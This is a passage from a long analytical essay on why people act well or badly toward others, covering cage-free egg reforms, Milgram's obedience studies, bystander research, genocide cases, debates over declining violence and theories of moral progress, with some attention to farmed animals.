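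The lack of alternatives is a weaker excuse, at least in rich countries. Of the 3,519 Californian stores in Vukina and colleagues' raw data, 1,524 sold no cage-free eggs. But their 15% figure comes from stores that sold both kinds, so those customers only had to choose a different carton, though poorer families may have felt unable to spend the extra $1.37. Beans and lentils have long been cheaper than meat, but many people don't regard them as a substitute. When Anthis asked about plant-based foods that closely resembled meat, dairy and eggs and cost the same, 56% said they would prefer to eat more of these and less of the animal versions, but a large minority did not.

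### Reforms and attempts to undo them

American hens have gained more from companies and laws than from individual shoppers. Bovay and Sumner (2013) report that specialty eggs, including cage-free ones, had 3.8% of the national market in early 2010. By 2025, about 45% of the country's hens lived outside cages. Several states had banned cages by then, and big buyers had promised to stop using eggs from caged hens, often after campaigners threatened their reputations. McDonald's, Costco and Taco Bell had made such promises by 2018, according to CBS News.

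Companies have mostly kept their promises to go cage-free. McDonald's reached its American target in early 2024, almost two years ahead of schedule. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, reported in 2025 that companies around the world had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free pledges due by 2024. But the supermarket chain Kroger lowered its goal from 100% cage-free by 2025 to about 70% by 2030, and Walmart fell well short of its 2025 target. Cage-free hens can walk about and spread their wings, though most still live in crowded sheds.

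Pork producers challenged Proposition 12, but the Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four in May 2023. In July 2025 the Trump administration sued California over its egg rules, which it blamed for high prices. Republicans in Congress have tried to stop states from setting welfare standards for products from other states, through the Save Our Bacon Act of 2025 and clauses in the House's farm bills of 2024 and 2026. When bird flu drove up egg prices in early 2025, Nevada suspended its cage-free law, and Arizona later postponed its own rule until 2034.

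Europe has moved slowly too. The European Union banned the barest cages for hens in 2012 but still allows larger ones. After 1.4 million people signed a petition against all cages, the European Commission promised that by the end of 2023 it would propose a phase-out, but it missed that deadline. In January 2026 the British government began consulting on a plan to phase out the remaining hen cages by 2032.

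Some governments have also restricted alternatives to factory-farmed meat. Florida and Alabama banned the sale of meat grown from animal cells in 2024, before any ordinary supermarket sold it. Five more states passed bans or temporary bans in 2025.

Chickens raised for meat have gained the least, although the United States kills about 9 billion of them a year and keeps only around 300 million laying hens. Hundreds of companies in Europe and North America promised to stop using the fastest-growing breeds by 2026. In late 2025, KFC, Nando's and several other restaurant chains in Britain abandoned that promise, citing the cost and extra carbon emissions of slower-growing birds.

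## What the cases have in common and how psychologists explain it

People behaved much better in some of these cases than in others, and there is little reason to think they were different kinds of people. The table compares the main features of the cases.

| Case | Who was affected | What acting well required | How visible they were | Law and custom | Share who acted well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
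| Household giving | People in need, at home and abroad | Money | Usually out of sight | Giving is optional but admired | Just under half of US households gave to charity in 2018 |
| Lost wallets | A local man | Writing an email and giving up any cash | A name and a grocery list | Both favoured returning the wallet | 40% with no money, 51% with $13.45 |
| Józefów, 1942 | About 1,500 Jews | Looking weak in front of comrades | Within arm's reach | Orders to kill, with permission to abstain | 10–20% |
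| Rwanda, 1994 | Roughly 490,000 to 660,000 Tutsi killed | Risking attack, sometimes death | Often neighbours | The authorities demanded killing | Over 80% of Hutu men not found guilty of violence, about 40% of any crime |
| Atlantic slavery | 12.5 million Africans shipped | Giving up sugar or profits | An ocean away from most buyers | Legal, and long considered normal | About 3% of Britons gave up sugar in the early 1790s |
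| Factory farming | 87.9 billion land animals a year | Paying more or eating less meat | Inside closed sheds | Legal and normal | 15% of eggs sold in California in 2018 were cage-free |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. A Hutu man counts as acting well if no court found him guilty, even if he stood and watched, but a hotel receptionist counts only if they sent an email.

People mostly did what those around them expected. Americans give away roughly a cent or two of each dollar, which is considered a respectable amount there. Among Bristol merchants in 1750, investing in a slave ship was socially acceptable. Seeing the victims restrained people less than one might hope. At Józefów, for example, the policemen walked into the forest beside the people they shot.

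How much people risk by acting well doesn't reliably predict whether they will. The policemen at Józefów risked little by refusing, yet at least 80% of them took part. In Rwanda, refusing could be fatal, yet most Hutu men committed no known violence. Part of the reason is that every policeman was there with a rifle and an assigned job, whereas many Hutu men had no Tutsi living nearby or were never approached by a recruiter.

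Two results don't fit the general pattern. Employees were more likely to return lost wallets that held more money, and Britain spent sixty years suppressing the slave trade after profiting from it for much longer.

### Obedience to authority

In 1961 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, began recruiting members of the public for what he said was a study of memory. Each volunteer became the "teacher" and met a "learner", who was really an actor. Whenever the learner got a word pair wrong, the teacher had to give him an electric shock, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps of 15 to 450. The shocks were fake, but in most versions the learner shouted from the next room, demanded to leave, and finally fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with four set phrases, from a polite request to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

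In the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, 65% of participants went to the maximum of 450 volts (Alexander Haslam and Reicher, 2012, *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*). But Milgram ran more than 20 versions. *Meta-Milgram* (Nick Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum. Rates for individual versions ranged from 0% to 92.5%, according to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, and JoVE's *Milgram's Obedience to Authority* gives several of the rates in between.

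| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch | 92.5% |
| Best-known version | 65% |
| In an office building instead of at Yale | 48% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher held the learner's hand to a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gave orders by phone | 23% |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refused to go on | 10% |

Each version of Milgram's experiment had only 20 or 40 participants, so small differences between versions mean little. The large differences match some of the historical record. For example, none of Nikolaus Hornig's men joined in shooting prisoners after he had refused. But obedience fell to 30% when participants had to touch the learner, while being close to the victims had no such effect on the policemen at Józefów. Milgram's participants had just met a likeable middle-aged man much like themselves, whereas the policemen had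 heard years of propaganda about their victims and were killing alongside their comrades.

Ethics committees no longer allow Milgram's full procedure, so modern versions stop at 150 volts. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger found that 70% of Americans were willing to go beyond that point, compared with 82.5% in a similar version of Milgram's experiment. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) found that 36 of 40 Polish participants pressed every switch up to 150 volts. In another group, who had first taught the learner the material themselves, 31 of 40 did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About four in five of Milgram's participants who passed 150 volts continued to 450, so people today would probably behave in much the same way, though researchers can't test this.

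Why people obeyed is less clear. Milgram thought they entered an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as instruments of the experimenter and no longer felt fully responsible. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think they were "engaged followers", who continued because they believed in the science. Their best evidence is that participants often continued when the experimenter said the experiment required it, but typically refused when he said they had no choice. Many were also pleased afterwards to have helped, and one wrote to Milgram, "I am happy to have been of service."

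Grzyb and Dolinski reply that the experimenter had promised people they could leave, so telling them they had no choice both gave an order and broke that promise. They also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as often when they thought they were helping with commercial market research. In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, Le and Caspar tested the theory with 70 people in Belgium, who took turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks. On average, participants followed 76.1% of orders, some of which were orders not to shock. Those who identified strongly with the experimenter were no more obedient than the rest.

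Milgram's own tapes also cast doubt on the idea that his participants were committed to science. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 sessions and found that no one who reached 450 volts had followed the rules of the memory test throughout. These participants broke the rules in 48.4% of the shock sequences, often by reading out the next question while the learner was screaming, compared with 30.6% for people who eventually refused. Participants who talked over the screams were no longer testing the learner's memory, though stress might explain the mistakes.

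Some participants may not have believed the shocks were real. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous*, reports evidence that most saw no danger, while Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* cites a reanalysis in which participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real. The 65% figure is therefore an uncertain estimate of how many people would kill a stranger on request. The differences between versions of the experiment are more useful, because general suspicion would not explain why so many people stopped when others did.

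The obedience explanation fits Rwanda fairly well. Killers there and in Cambodia often told the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar that they had followed orders, according to Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, though they had an obvious motive to shift the blame. In *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context*, Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama (2022) ordered 144 Rwandan students to shock each other. Students refused more often if they were less deferential to authority or thought their families had suffered more in the genocide. The shocks were mild and the students had consented to take part, so the experiment is limited evidence about why people obey orders to kill.

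Belief in the cause explains the zealots better. Haslam and Reicher point out that Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, worked out many of the details himself and defied Himmler when he thought Himmler was too soft. Nobody orders people to buy cheap eggs, so neither account explains much about shoppers or donors.

### Bystanders

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and newspapers reported that 38 people had watched for half an hour without helping. Researchers have since questioned that story, but it prompted the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané to study why people fail to act. In their 1968 experiment, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Everyone who thought they were the only listener eventually went for help, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané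 concluded that people feel less responsible for helping when more people share the responsibility.

This finding has held up, though the effect is modest. In *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), Fischer, Krueger and colleagues combined studies of more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about 0.35 standard deviations on average. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In an experiment described in *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those with company. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. The presence of others may matter less in dangerous situations because the danger makes it obvious that the victim needs help.

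In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues analysed security-camera recordings of real conflicts and found more hopeful results. Somebody intervened in about nine in ten of them, with no clear difference between the three countries. Each extra bystander raised the odds of someone intervening by about 10%. The conflicts ranged from animated arguments to serious violence, and a calming gesture counted as intervening, so many interventions required little courage.

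A victim in a crowd can also be fairly safe even if most people do nothing. If each of 16 bystanders had a one in eight chance of stepping in, independently of the others, at least one would do so 88% of the time. One helper can be enough to pull two drunks apart, but fugitives from the Nazis might need several.

Bystanders also have much less power when the attacker has the authority of the state. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* (Levine, Walton and colleagues, 2025) transcribes what people on the pavement said while a Minneapolis police officer knelt on Floyd's neck in May 2020. In less than twelve minutes, the bystanders made 205 attempts to intervene by speaking to Floyd or the police. They told the officers that Floyd couldn't breathe and then that he was unresponsive. The officers mostly ignored them or told them to stay on the pavement, and Floyd died.

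Bystander research helps explain why people give little to charity, since each potential donor can assume that someone richer will give. It may also explain some of the inaction in occupied Warsaw, though fear was a very good reason for it. It can't explain why people join in the killing.

### Excuses and righteous violence

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people with ordinary moral standards avoid applying them to their own actions. He called this moral disengagement and described eight ways of doing it. People can find a worthy purpose for the harm they do, give it a bland name, or compare it with something worse. They can blame a superior, spread the responsibility across a group, or play down the consequences. They can think of the victims as less than human, or decide that they brought it on themselves.

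Every harmful case includes examples of people making the harm seem more acceptable. Udo Klausa called his part in persecuting Jews "only administration". One policeman at Józefów said he had shot only children, reasoning that they could not live without their mothers, whom the man beside him had already shot. When people are about to eat an animal, they judge it to have less of a mind.

In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues had students set the strength of electric shocks for other people. Students who overheard an assistant describe those people as animals chose stronger shocks. Most later evidence comes from questionnaires. A 2014 meta-analysis by Gianluca Gini and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression in children and teenagers, but bullies may invent their excuses afterwards. Bandura's list describes how people live with harm better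 than it predicts who will commit it, partly because the list is so broad that almost any excuse would fit it.

In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that people who hurt others usually need no excuse, because they feel they ought to do it, for example to punish, take revenge or defend their group. If so, appealing to a killer's conscience could make him more violent. In experiments published in 2017, Rai and two colleagues found that dehumanising people made participants more willing to harm them for money but no more willing to harm them for moral reasons. A plausible reason is that there is little point in punishing someone who can't understand what he did wrong.

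Their theory fits the guards from Helmbrechts, who went on killing Jewish women after orders to stop, and the policemen who shot elderly Poles in revenge for a comrade. It also fits Rwandans who thought they were defending themselves against the RPF. It doesn't fit the man who vomited in the woods, or the Rwandans who only looted. Nor does it fit buying eggs from caged hens, which nobody does because they think the hens deserve to be caged.

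### Loyalty to one's own group

Psychologists and economists use the term parochial altruism for sacrifices that people make for their own group, often combined with hostility to outsiders. In 2007 the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated thousands of generations of competing groups. Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders did well alone, because altruists made sacrifices that benefited others and hostile people lost the gains from peaceful trade. The two could spread together, because groups with many hostile altruists won wars. The result depends on how often early humans fought, which is uncertain.

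In experiments, people often favour their own group but are less often hostile to others. Daniel Balliet and colleagues combined 212 results in 2014 and found that people cooperated more with members of their own group, by about 0.32 standard deviations. They were mainly favouring insiders rather than trying to hurt outsiders. In a 2008 experiment by Nir Halevy and colleagues, people could pay to help their group, with or without harming a rival group. Most who paid chose the option that did no harm.

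Group loyalty explains more of these cases than obedience does. It makes people more dependable to their group, whether the group is helping others or harming them. Most charitable money goes to causes close to the giver. Browning thinks conformity kept most of the policemen shooting, and social ties seem to have helped recruit killers in Rwanda, but many of the people who hid Jews were also motivated by group norms.

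### Large numbers of victims

People find it hard to care in proportion to the number of victims. In a 1992 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* (Dickert, Kleber and colleagues, 2016) describes how willingness to donate often falls as the number of victims rises.

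A well-known claim is that people help one identified victim more than they help victims described by statistics. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 and invited them to donate some of it. People who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14.

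Later studies have mostly found a much smaller effect or none. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley put the average correlation at 0.05, and a large attempt in 2023 to repeat the Rokia experiment found no effect. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) found no advantage for appeals about one person. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) found that a picture of a child made people feel more emotion but did not make them more willing to donate. Sabato and Kogut's *Happy to help—if it's not too sad* (2021) found that people favoured identified victims when they were in a bad mood but not when they were in a good one.

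The evidence that people respond weakly to numbers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that seeing a single face makes them give more. This weak response helps explain why total giving hardly depends on the scale of need, and why the slaughter of 88 billion animals doesn't trouble people much more than the slaughter of 8 billion would. But it can't be the main reason people kill their neighbours with machetes.

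### Do people have stable characters?

Some philosophers think this research undermines the whole idea of moral character. In 1999 Gilbert Harman suggested that people may have no character traits of the kind we ordinarily attribute to them. In *Lack of Character* (2002), John Doris doubted only that people have traits that are consistent across very different situations.

Psychologists rely on experiments in which trivial changes in people's circumstances had large effects on whether they helped. In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones, then had a woman drop a folder of papers near each caller. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped her, compared with 1 of the 25 who hadn't. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with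 10% of those in a hurry.

The dime experiment is weak evidence, because other researchers failed to reproduce its result within a few years. Philip Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, is weaker still. Haslam and Reicher point out that Zimbardo told the guards to make the prisoners feel afraid and powerless, and some guards still didn't treat them brutally. Haslam and Reicher gave no such coaching in their own prison study, and the prisoners successfully challenged the guards.

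Doris's better evidence is about how consistently people behave across situations. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to lie, cheat and steal. Honesty in one situation correlated with honesty in another at only 0.23 on average.

The psychologist Seymour Epstein replied that single acts are a noisy measure of anything. If honesty in one situation has a correlation of *r* with honesty in another, then a person's average over *k* situations should have a correlation with their average over *k* others of

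*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.23 and *k* at 20, this is 0.86, so someone who is honest more often than most people this year will probably be so next year too. That helps in choosing a friend or an accountant, whom we deal with many times. But the people in the forest at Józefów met each policeman only once, and a single act is much harder to predict.

Other critics question what the experiments measure. Rachana Kamtekar argues that character lies in how a person weighs competing reasons, so a compassionate person might still obey Milgram's experimenter. Milgram's participants did sweat, argue and plead to stop. John Sabini and Maury Silver think the experiments mostly reveal one specific weakness, people's tendency to lose confidence in their own judgement and fear embarrassment when those around them seem untroubled. Followers of Aristotle add that virtue was always supposed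 to be rare.

Harman goes too far, since Milgram's participants faced the same experimenter and the same screams, and some of them refused. The same three policemen in Mir consistently kept away from operations against Jews. But Doris is probably right that very few people are good in every situation. Even the timber merchant in Battalion 101 gave way when his sympathetic commander was absent. If the critics can defend character only by accepting that virtue is rare, then a potential victim still can't count on most people to be virtuous.

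### What none of the theories explains

None of these theories predicts that people return lost wallets more often when the wallets contain more money. Cohn and colleagues attribute this to the wish not to feel like a thief. That wish can restrain people only if they would recognise what they are doing as theft, and British investors in slave ships apparently did not.

Abolition is even harder to explain. The people it helped were distant, foreign and very numerous, and each supporter could have left the work to others. Righteous anger helps explain why campaigners persisted, since moral conviction can override self-interest in a good cause as well as a bad one. It doesn't explain the timing, because some people had believed for centuries that slavery was wrong. The explanation has to include politics, religion and revolts by enslaved people, which laboratory experiments leave out.

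The theories also do little to explain people like Félicité Niyitegeka, who stayed with the Tutsi she was sheltering and died with them. Her faith and her role at the church centre must have mattered, but others with the same faith and similar roles joined the killers or left.

### Traits, situations and institutions

If good conduct depended mainly on fixed traits, a society could make itself safer by finding the right people and giving them the dangerous jobs, but no current test identifies them well enough. In Le and Caspar's study, one of the best predictors of refusing to give shocks was right-wing authoritarianism, with lower scorers refusing more often (r = −0.42). The score accounted for about 18% of the variation in refusals among 70 people, in a task where refusing carried no penalty.

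Situations are easier to change. In Milgram's laboratory, obedience fell substantially when two colleagues dissented, when the victim was in the same room, or when the experimenter was absent. But good behaviour that depends on such conditions will end when they change, and the people who run an institution can change them to make refusal harder.

Laws and organisations can keep a situation in place for decades, as Britain's ban on the slave trade did, without requiring everyone who obeys them to be kind. The largest harms also happened through laws and organisations. Courts returned runaway slaves to their owners, and a police force sent Battalion 101 to Józefów. Even a good institution can end quickly, as when the United States closed its aid agency within six months of freezing its funds.

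Institutions also determine how much a few decent people can achieve. If a commander has 500 men and needs 100 to carry out a massacre, 401 of them must refuse before he runs short. In an American criminal trial, one juror can block a conviction.

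## Whether human behaviour has improved over time

The abolition of slavery is the best-known case of people coming to treat strangers better than their ancestors did. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that abolition was part of a decline in violence that has lasted thousands of years.

Pinker estimates that war killed an average of about 524 people per 100,000 a year in societies without a state. In the twentieth century, wars, genocides and man-made famines together killed about 60 per 100,000 a year. Homicide rates in Western Europe fell ten- to fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. Battle deaths fell from almost 300 per 100,000 a year during the Second World War to less than 1 in the early 2000s.

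The figures for stateless societies are the least reliable. They come from a small number of tribes and burial sites, and critics object that researchers are more likely to write about places where many people died violently. The homicide figures are much more reliable because several European countries have court and coroners' records going back centuries.

Pinker attributes the decline in violence to five developments rather than to a change in human nature: governments that punish aggressors, trade that makes other people more valuable alive than dead, books and travel that help people imagine strangers' lives, the growing influence of women, and the spread of reasoning. The first two don't require anyone to care about anyone else. A man who leaves his neighbour alone because he fears prison may attack him once the police stop coming. Governments can also promote violence, as in the Rwandan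 genocide, when the authorities demanded the killing.

### How long must a peace last?

No war since 1945 has been nearly as deadly as the Second World War. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that this does not show countries have become more peaceful. Deaths divided by world population measure one person's risk of dying in a war, but population growth in countries at peace lowers that rate without making any government less willing to fight. Braumoeller instead counted how often countries used force against each other, relative to the number of pairs that could plausibly have fought. He found no steady decline over two centuries, though the rate fell by about half after the Cold War. Wars that did start were as likely as ever to become very deadly.

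Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people. The table gives the average time between large conflicts. The last column scales each death toll up to the world population of 2015, as Pinker does.

| Deaths | Average gap, actual deaths | Average gap, scaled deaths |
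|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 34 years | 13 years |
| At least 5 million | 93 years | 35 years |
| At least 10 million | 133 years | 52 years |
| At least 50 million | 346 years | 104 years |

Wars that kill 10 million people are only about four times as rare as wars that kill 1 million. A single war can kill more people than hundreds of others combined, so a few quiet decades are very weak evidence about the average death toll. By contrast, a few hundred men are enough to estimate average male height well, because although plenty of men are two metres tall, nobody is four metres tall.

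Suppose the risk of a war that kills at least 5 million people is the same every year, and such wars come 93 years apart on average. The chance of going 60 years without one is *e*^(−60/93), or about 52%. The peace would have to last about 279 years before the chance of it happening by luck fell below 5%.

The 93-year average is probably too long for modern times, because it includes centuries when the world had only a few hundred million people and a war could hardly kill 5 million. But even with the scaled gap of 35 years, sixty quiet years would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Aaron Clauset studied wars between states since 1823 and calculated in 2018 that the post-war pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years to be statistically convincing.

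The choice of starting date also matters, because anyone who starts counting just after the worst war on record will very likely find a decline. In his part of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, Cirillo compares belief in the long peace to the mistake of a Texan who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes.

Scaling death tolls to modern populations is also a problem when the original estimates are uncertain. Historians' estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 to 36 million deaths. Scaled to the 2015 population, that becomes 240 million to over a billion, compared with about 228 million for the Second World War. The estimates draw on a fall in the number of people recorded in the Chinese tax census, but Cirillo and Taleb point out that the rebellion may have left fewer officials to count people.

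The data do not show whether the risk of a great war has fallen or stayed the same, as Cirillo and Taleb themselves write. Their argument does not cast doubt on the fall in homicide, because one murder barely changes a country's rate. It is reasonable to believe that Europeans have become much less likely to murder each other, while remaining unsure whether their governments have become less likely to start a catastrophic war.

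### Deaths in 2025

Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), the annual update of the most widely used database on armed conflict. That was up from 187,000 in 2024, as Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) reports. The only worse year since the Rwandan genocide was 2022, when about 317,000 people died, according to the writer Dror Poleg's chart of the same data.

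Uppsala University counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people. Deliberate attacks on civilians killed about 76,500, more than five times as many as the year before, mainly because of massacres after a paramilitary alliance captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Provisional death counts for the first four months of 2026 were nearly double those for the same months of 2025, according to Lebanon24's *العالم أمام رقم مقلق*.

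With a world population of 8.2 billion, the 2025 total is about 3 deaths per 100,000 people. Battle deaths alone were about 1.9 per 100,000, which is higher than when Pinker wrote his book but less than 1% of the rate during the Second World War. The recent increase and the quieter decades before it are both too short to prove or refute a trend measured in centuries.

### Why moral concern might widen

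In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer explains moral progress as a result of reasoning. He suggests that altruism began as an evolved tendency to help relatives and members of one's own group. Once people had to justify their conduct to each other, they needed reasons that others could accept, which "because it benefits me" was not. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it can take people further than they meant to go. Someone who accepts that their own interests count no more than a neighbour's will find it hard to explain why those interests count more than a foreigner's, or why an animal's pain doesn't count at all.

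But many people follow moral reasoning only part of the way. Most Americans accept that farmed animals feel pain much as humans do, yet they keep buying factory-farmed meat.

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, put more weight on living conditions. They call a morality inclusivist if it rejects limits on moral standing based on groups such as race, nationality or species. They argue that such a morality spreads widely and lasts only where people have escaped the harsh conditions in which humans evolved. Their chapter *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Inclusivist Moral Progress* compares people to a water flea that grows spines and a helmet only if it detects predators' chemicals while developing. The armour slows the flea down, so the flea is better off without it in safe water. On this theory, humans become hostile to outsiders when they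 detect signs of threat.

The theory also predicts that moral gains will erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have. That fits Rwanda, where extremists used the advance of a rebel army to portray Tutsi neighbours as enemies, and Germany, where the threat from Jews was imaginary. The theory is worse at predicting who is most inclusive in peacetime, so security may do more to prevent persecution than to make people generous. In the survey by Cappelen and colleagues, people in richer countries were slightly less even-handed between strangers and people close to them. Israelis, who have lived through many wars, were among the least even-handed, but Ethiopians, who have also lived through war and are far poorer, were the most even-handed.

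The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson doubts that argument or comfort is enough, because those who benefit from an injustice are good at explaining it away. *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, the University of Bath's summary of one of her lectures, describes John Newton, a deeply religious man who took part in the slave trade without moral scruples. He came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

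Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that people can test moral principles by living under them, and that they are more likely to correct their biases when everyone affected has a say. After slavery, people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States had to work out what free labour meant. British abolitionists had mostly expected freed people to go on working much as before. The freed people fought over the terms of their work, which helped change what others understood by freedom. Anderson's account explains better than Singer's why the moral arguments against slavery had little effect for centuries. But the Nazis also built a mass movement, so a theory of progress through movements needs a way to tell in advance which ones will extend moral concern to more people. Anderson would look at whether the people affected can take part.

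Buchanan and Powell do not think that further progress is inevitable, or perhaps even probable.

### Cooperation and everyday kindness

A decline in violence does not necessarily mean that people have become kinder. The best long-run evidence on how people treat strangers comes from experiments called social dilemmas. In a typical one, four students each receive $10 and can put any amount of it into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. Each dollar a student contributes earns the group $2 but returns only 50 cents to her, so she makes the most money by keeping everything while the others contribute.

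Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, combined American experiments of this kind from 1956 to 2017. They expected the 511 experiments to show a decline in cooperation (Salon, *Surprisingly, studies find that Americans are actually becoming more cooperative*, 2022), but across more than 63,000 participants (VU Amsterdam, *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years*) they found a slight increase. Spadaro suggests that individualism may help people to trust strangers, since they depend less on a close group.

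China shows the same trend. *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined 254 studies from 1999 to 2019 and found a larger rise in cooperation over a shorter time. Cooperation rose alongside incomes, city living, higher education and internet use. Because these all grew together, the data can't establish which of them mattered, if any did.

Most of the participants in both countries were students, playing for small sums with people much like themselves. A student who contributes to the pot also hopes to gain from it. The experiments are fairly good evidence that young people have not become more selfish towards strangers, but they provide little evidence of how people treat famine victims or chickens.

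The *World Happiness Report*, an annual study of wellbeing, uses a worldwide Gallup survey that asks whether people have donated money, volunteered or helped a stranger in the past month. The 2023 edition found that these acts were about 25% more common than before the Covid pandemic. By 2024 the increase had shrunk to about 10%, according to the 2025 edition. The survey relies on self-reports and counts a person who gives a dollar the same as one who gives a thousand. The share of American households that donate to charity was falling for many years before the pandemic, so a few years of higher survey results are weak evidence of long-term improvement.

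### The belief that morals are declining

Most people think other people are becoming less moral. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) collected 177 survey questions about whether morals were changing, which pollsters had asked a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. A majority reported a decline on 84% of the questions. The result was almost the same for 58 questions asked in 59 other countries. Americans were no more likely to report a decline in 2019 than in 1949.

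"The Illusion of Moral Decline" also examined survey questions about the present, such as whether respondents had recently let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue or had been mugged. If morals had been declining for decades, the answers should have worsened over time. But across 107 questions put to about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020, the survey year explained on average less than 0.3% of the variation in answers.

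That statistic could hide a moderate change in either direction. Suppose the share of people who say they helped a stranger falls steadily from 55% to 45% over the whole period. The year would explain only about 0.33% of the variation in answers, because most of it would still be between people in the same year. The surveys therefore rule out a moral collapse, but not a moderate decline or improvement. Any evidence they provide against decline also counts against much improvement.

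Mastroianni and Gilbert think the belief in decline comes from two biases. People hear more about strangers' bad behaviour than their good behaviour, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. This predicts that the illusion should disappear for times people can't remember. In one of their studies, 387 Americans rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at various times, on a scale from 1 to 7:

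| Time | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the respondent's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before birth | 5.14 |
| Year of birth | 5.13 |
| When the respondent was 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

Respondents, whatever their age, apparently thought the decline began around the time they were born. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024) repeated this study with 533 people and found the same pattern. Respondents in another of the original studies thought people they knew personally had improved over 15 years.

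The researchers left out questions whose moral relevance people dispute, such as church attendance. Someone who regards the loss of religion as moral decline may therefore be right that religion has declined, and disagree with the researchers only about what morality is. Still, people's impressions of moral change are clearly a poor substitute for records of what others did.

### Counting animals

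Most claims of moral progress are based only on how humans are treated. While deaths in battle fell in the decades after 1945, the number of animals killed for food rose steeply.

Slaughterhouses now kill about 360,000 land animals for every person who dies in organised violence. Anyone who thinks killing an animal is more than 1/360,000 as bad as killing a person must regard the slaughter as the greater harm. On that view, even if war ended tomorrow, the world would still be far more violent than it was in 1900. For someone who gives animals no moral weight, the growth of factory farming has no bearing on whether human behaviour has improved.

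People have become less tolerant of open cruelty to animals. Pinker describes crowds in sixteenth-century Paris who watched cats burn to death for entertainment, which would be a crime in France today. This change has done little for animals whose suffering is unintended. Chickens in modern sheds suffer as a side effect of producing cheap meat, although neither the farmers nor their customers want them to.

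If the population and the number of murders both double, each person's risk of being murdered stays the same, but twice as many people are killed. The rate is a better measure of how far people can trust each other, while the total is a better measure of harm. Both have risen for farmed animals, because the average person now eats more of them and there are more people.

### Wrongs that nobody notices

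Factory farming is one possible example of a great wrong that most people accept. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that at least one such wrong is probably happening now, even if nobody can identify it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing on a large scale, roughly comparable to victimising a million people a year, for which many members of society share responsibility.

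Williams's first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society persecuted some group, exploited foreigners or tortured prisoners, and many of its members thought they were behaving well. The Romans, who crucified people and kept slaves, considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. People today are in much the same position, so they probably have blind spots too. He adds that a generation free of moral error would probably have been raised by people almost free of it, but his own parents grew up when racial segregation was taken for granted.

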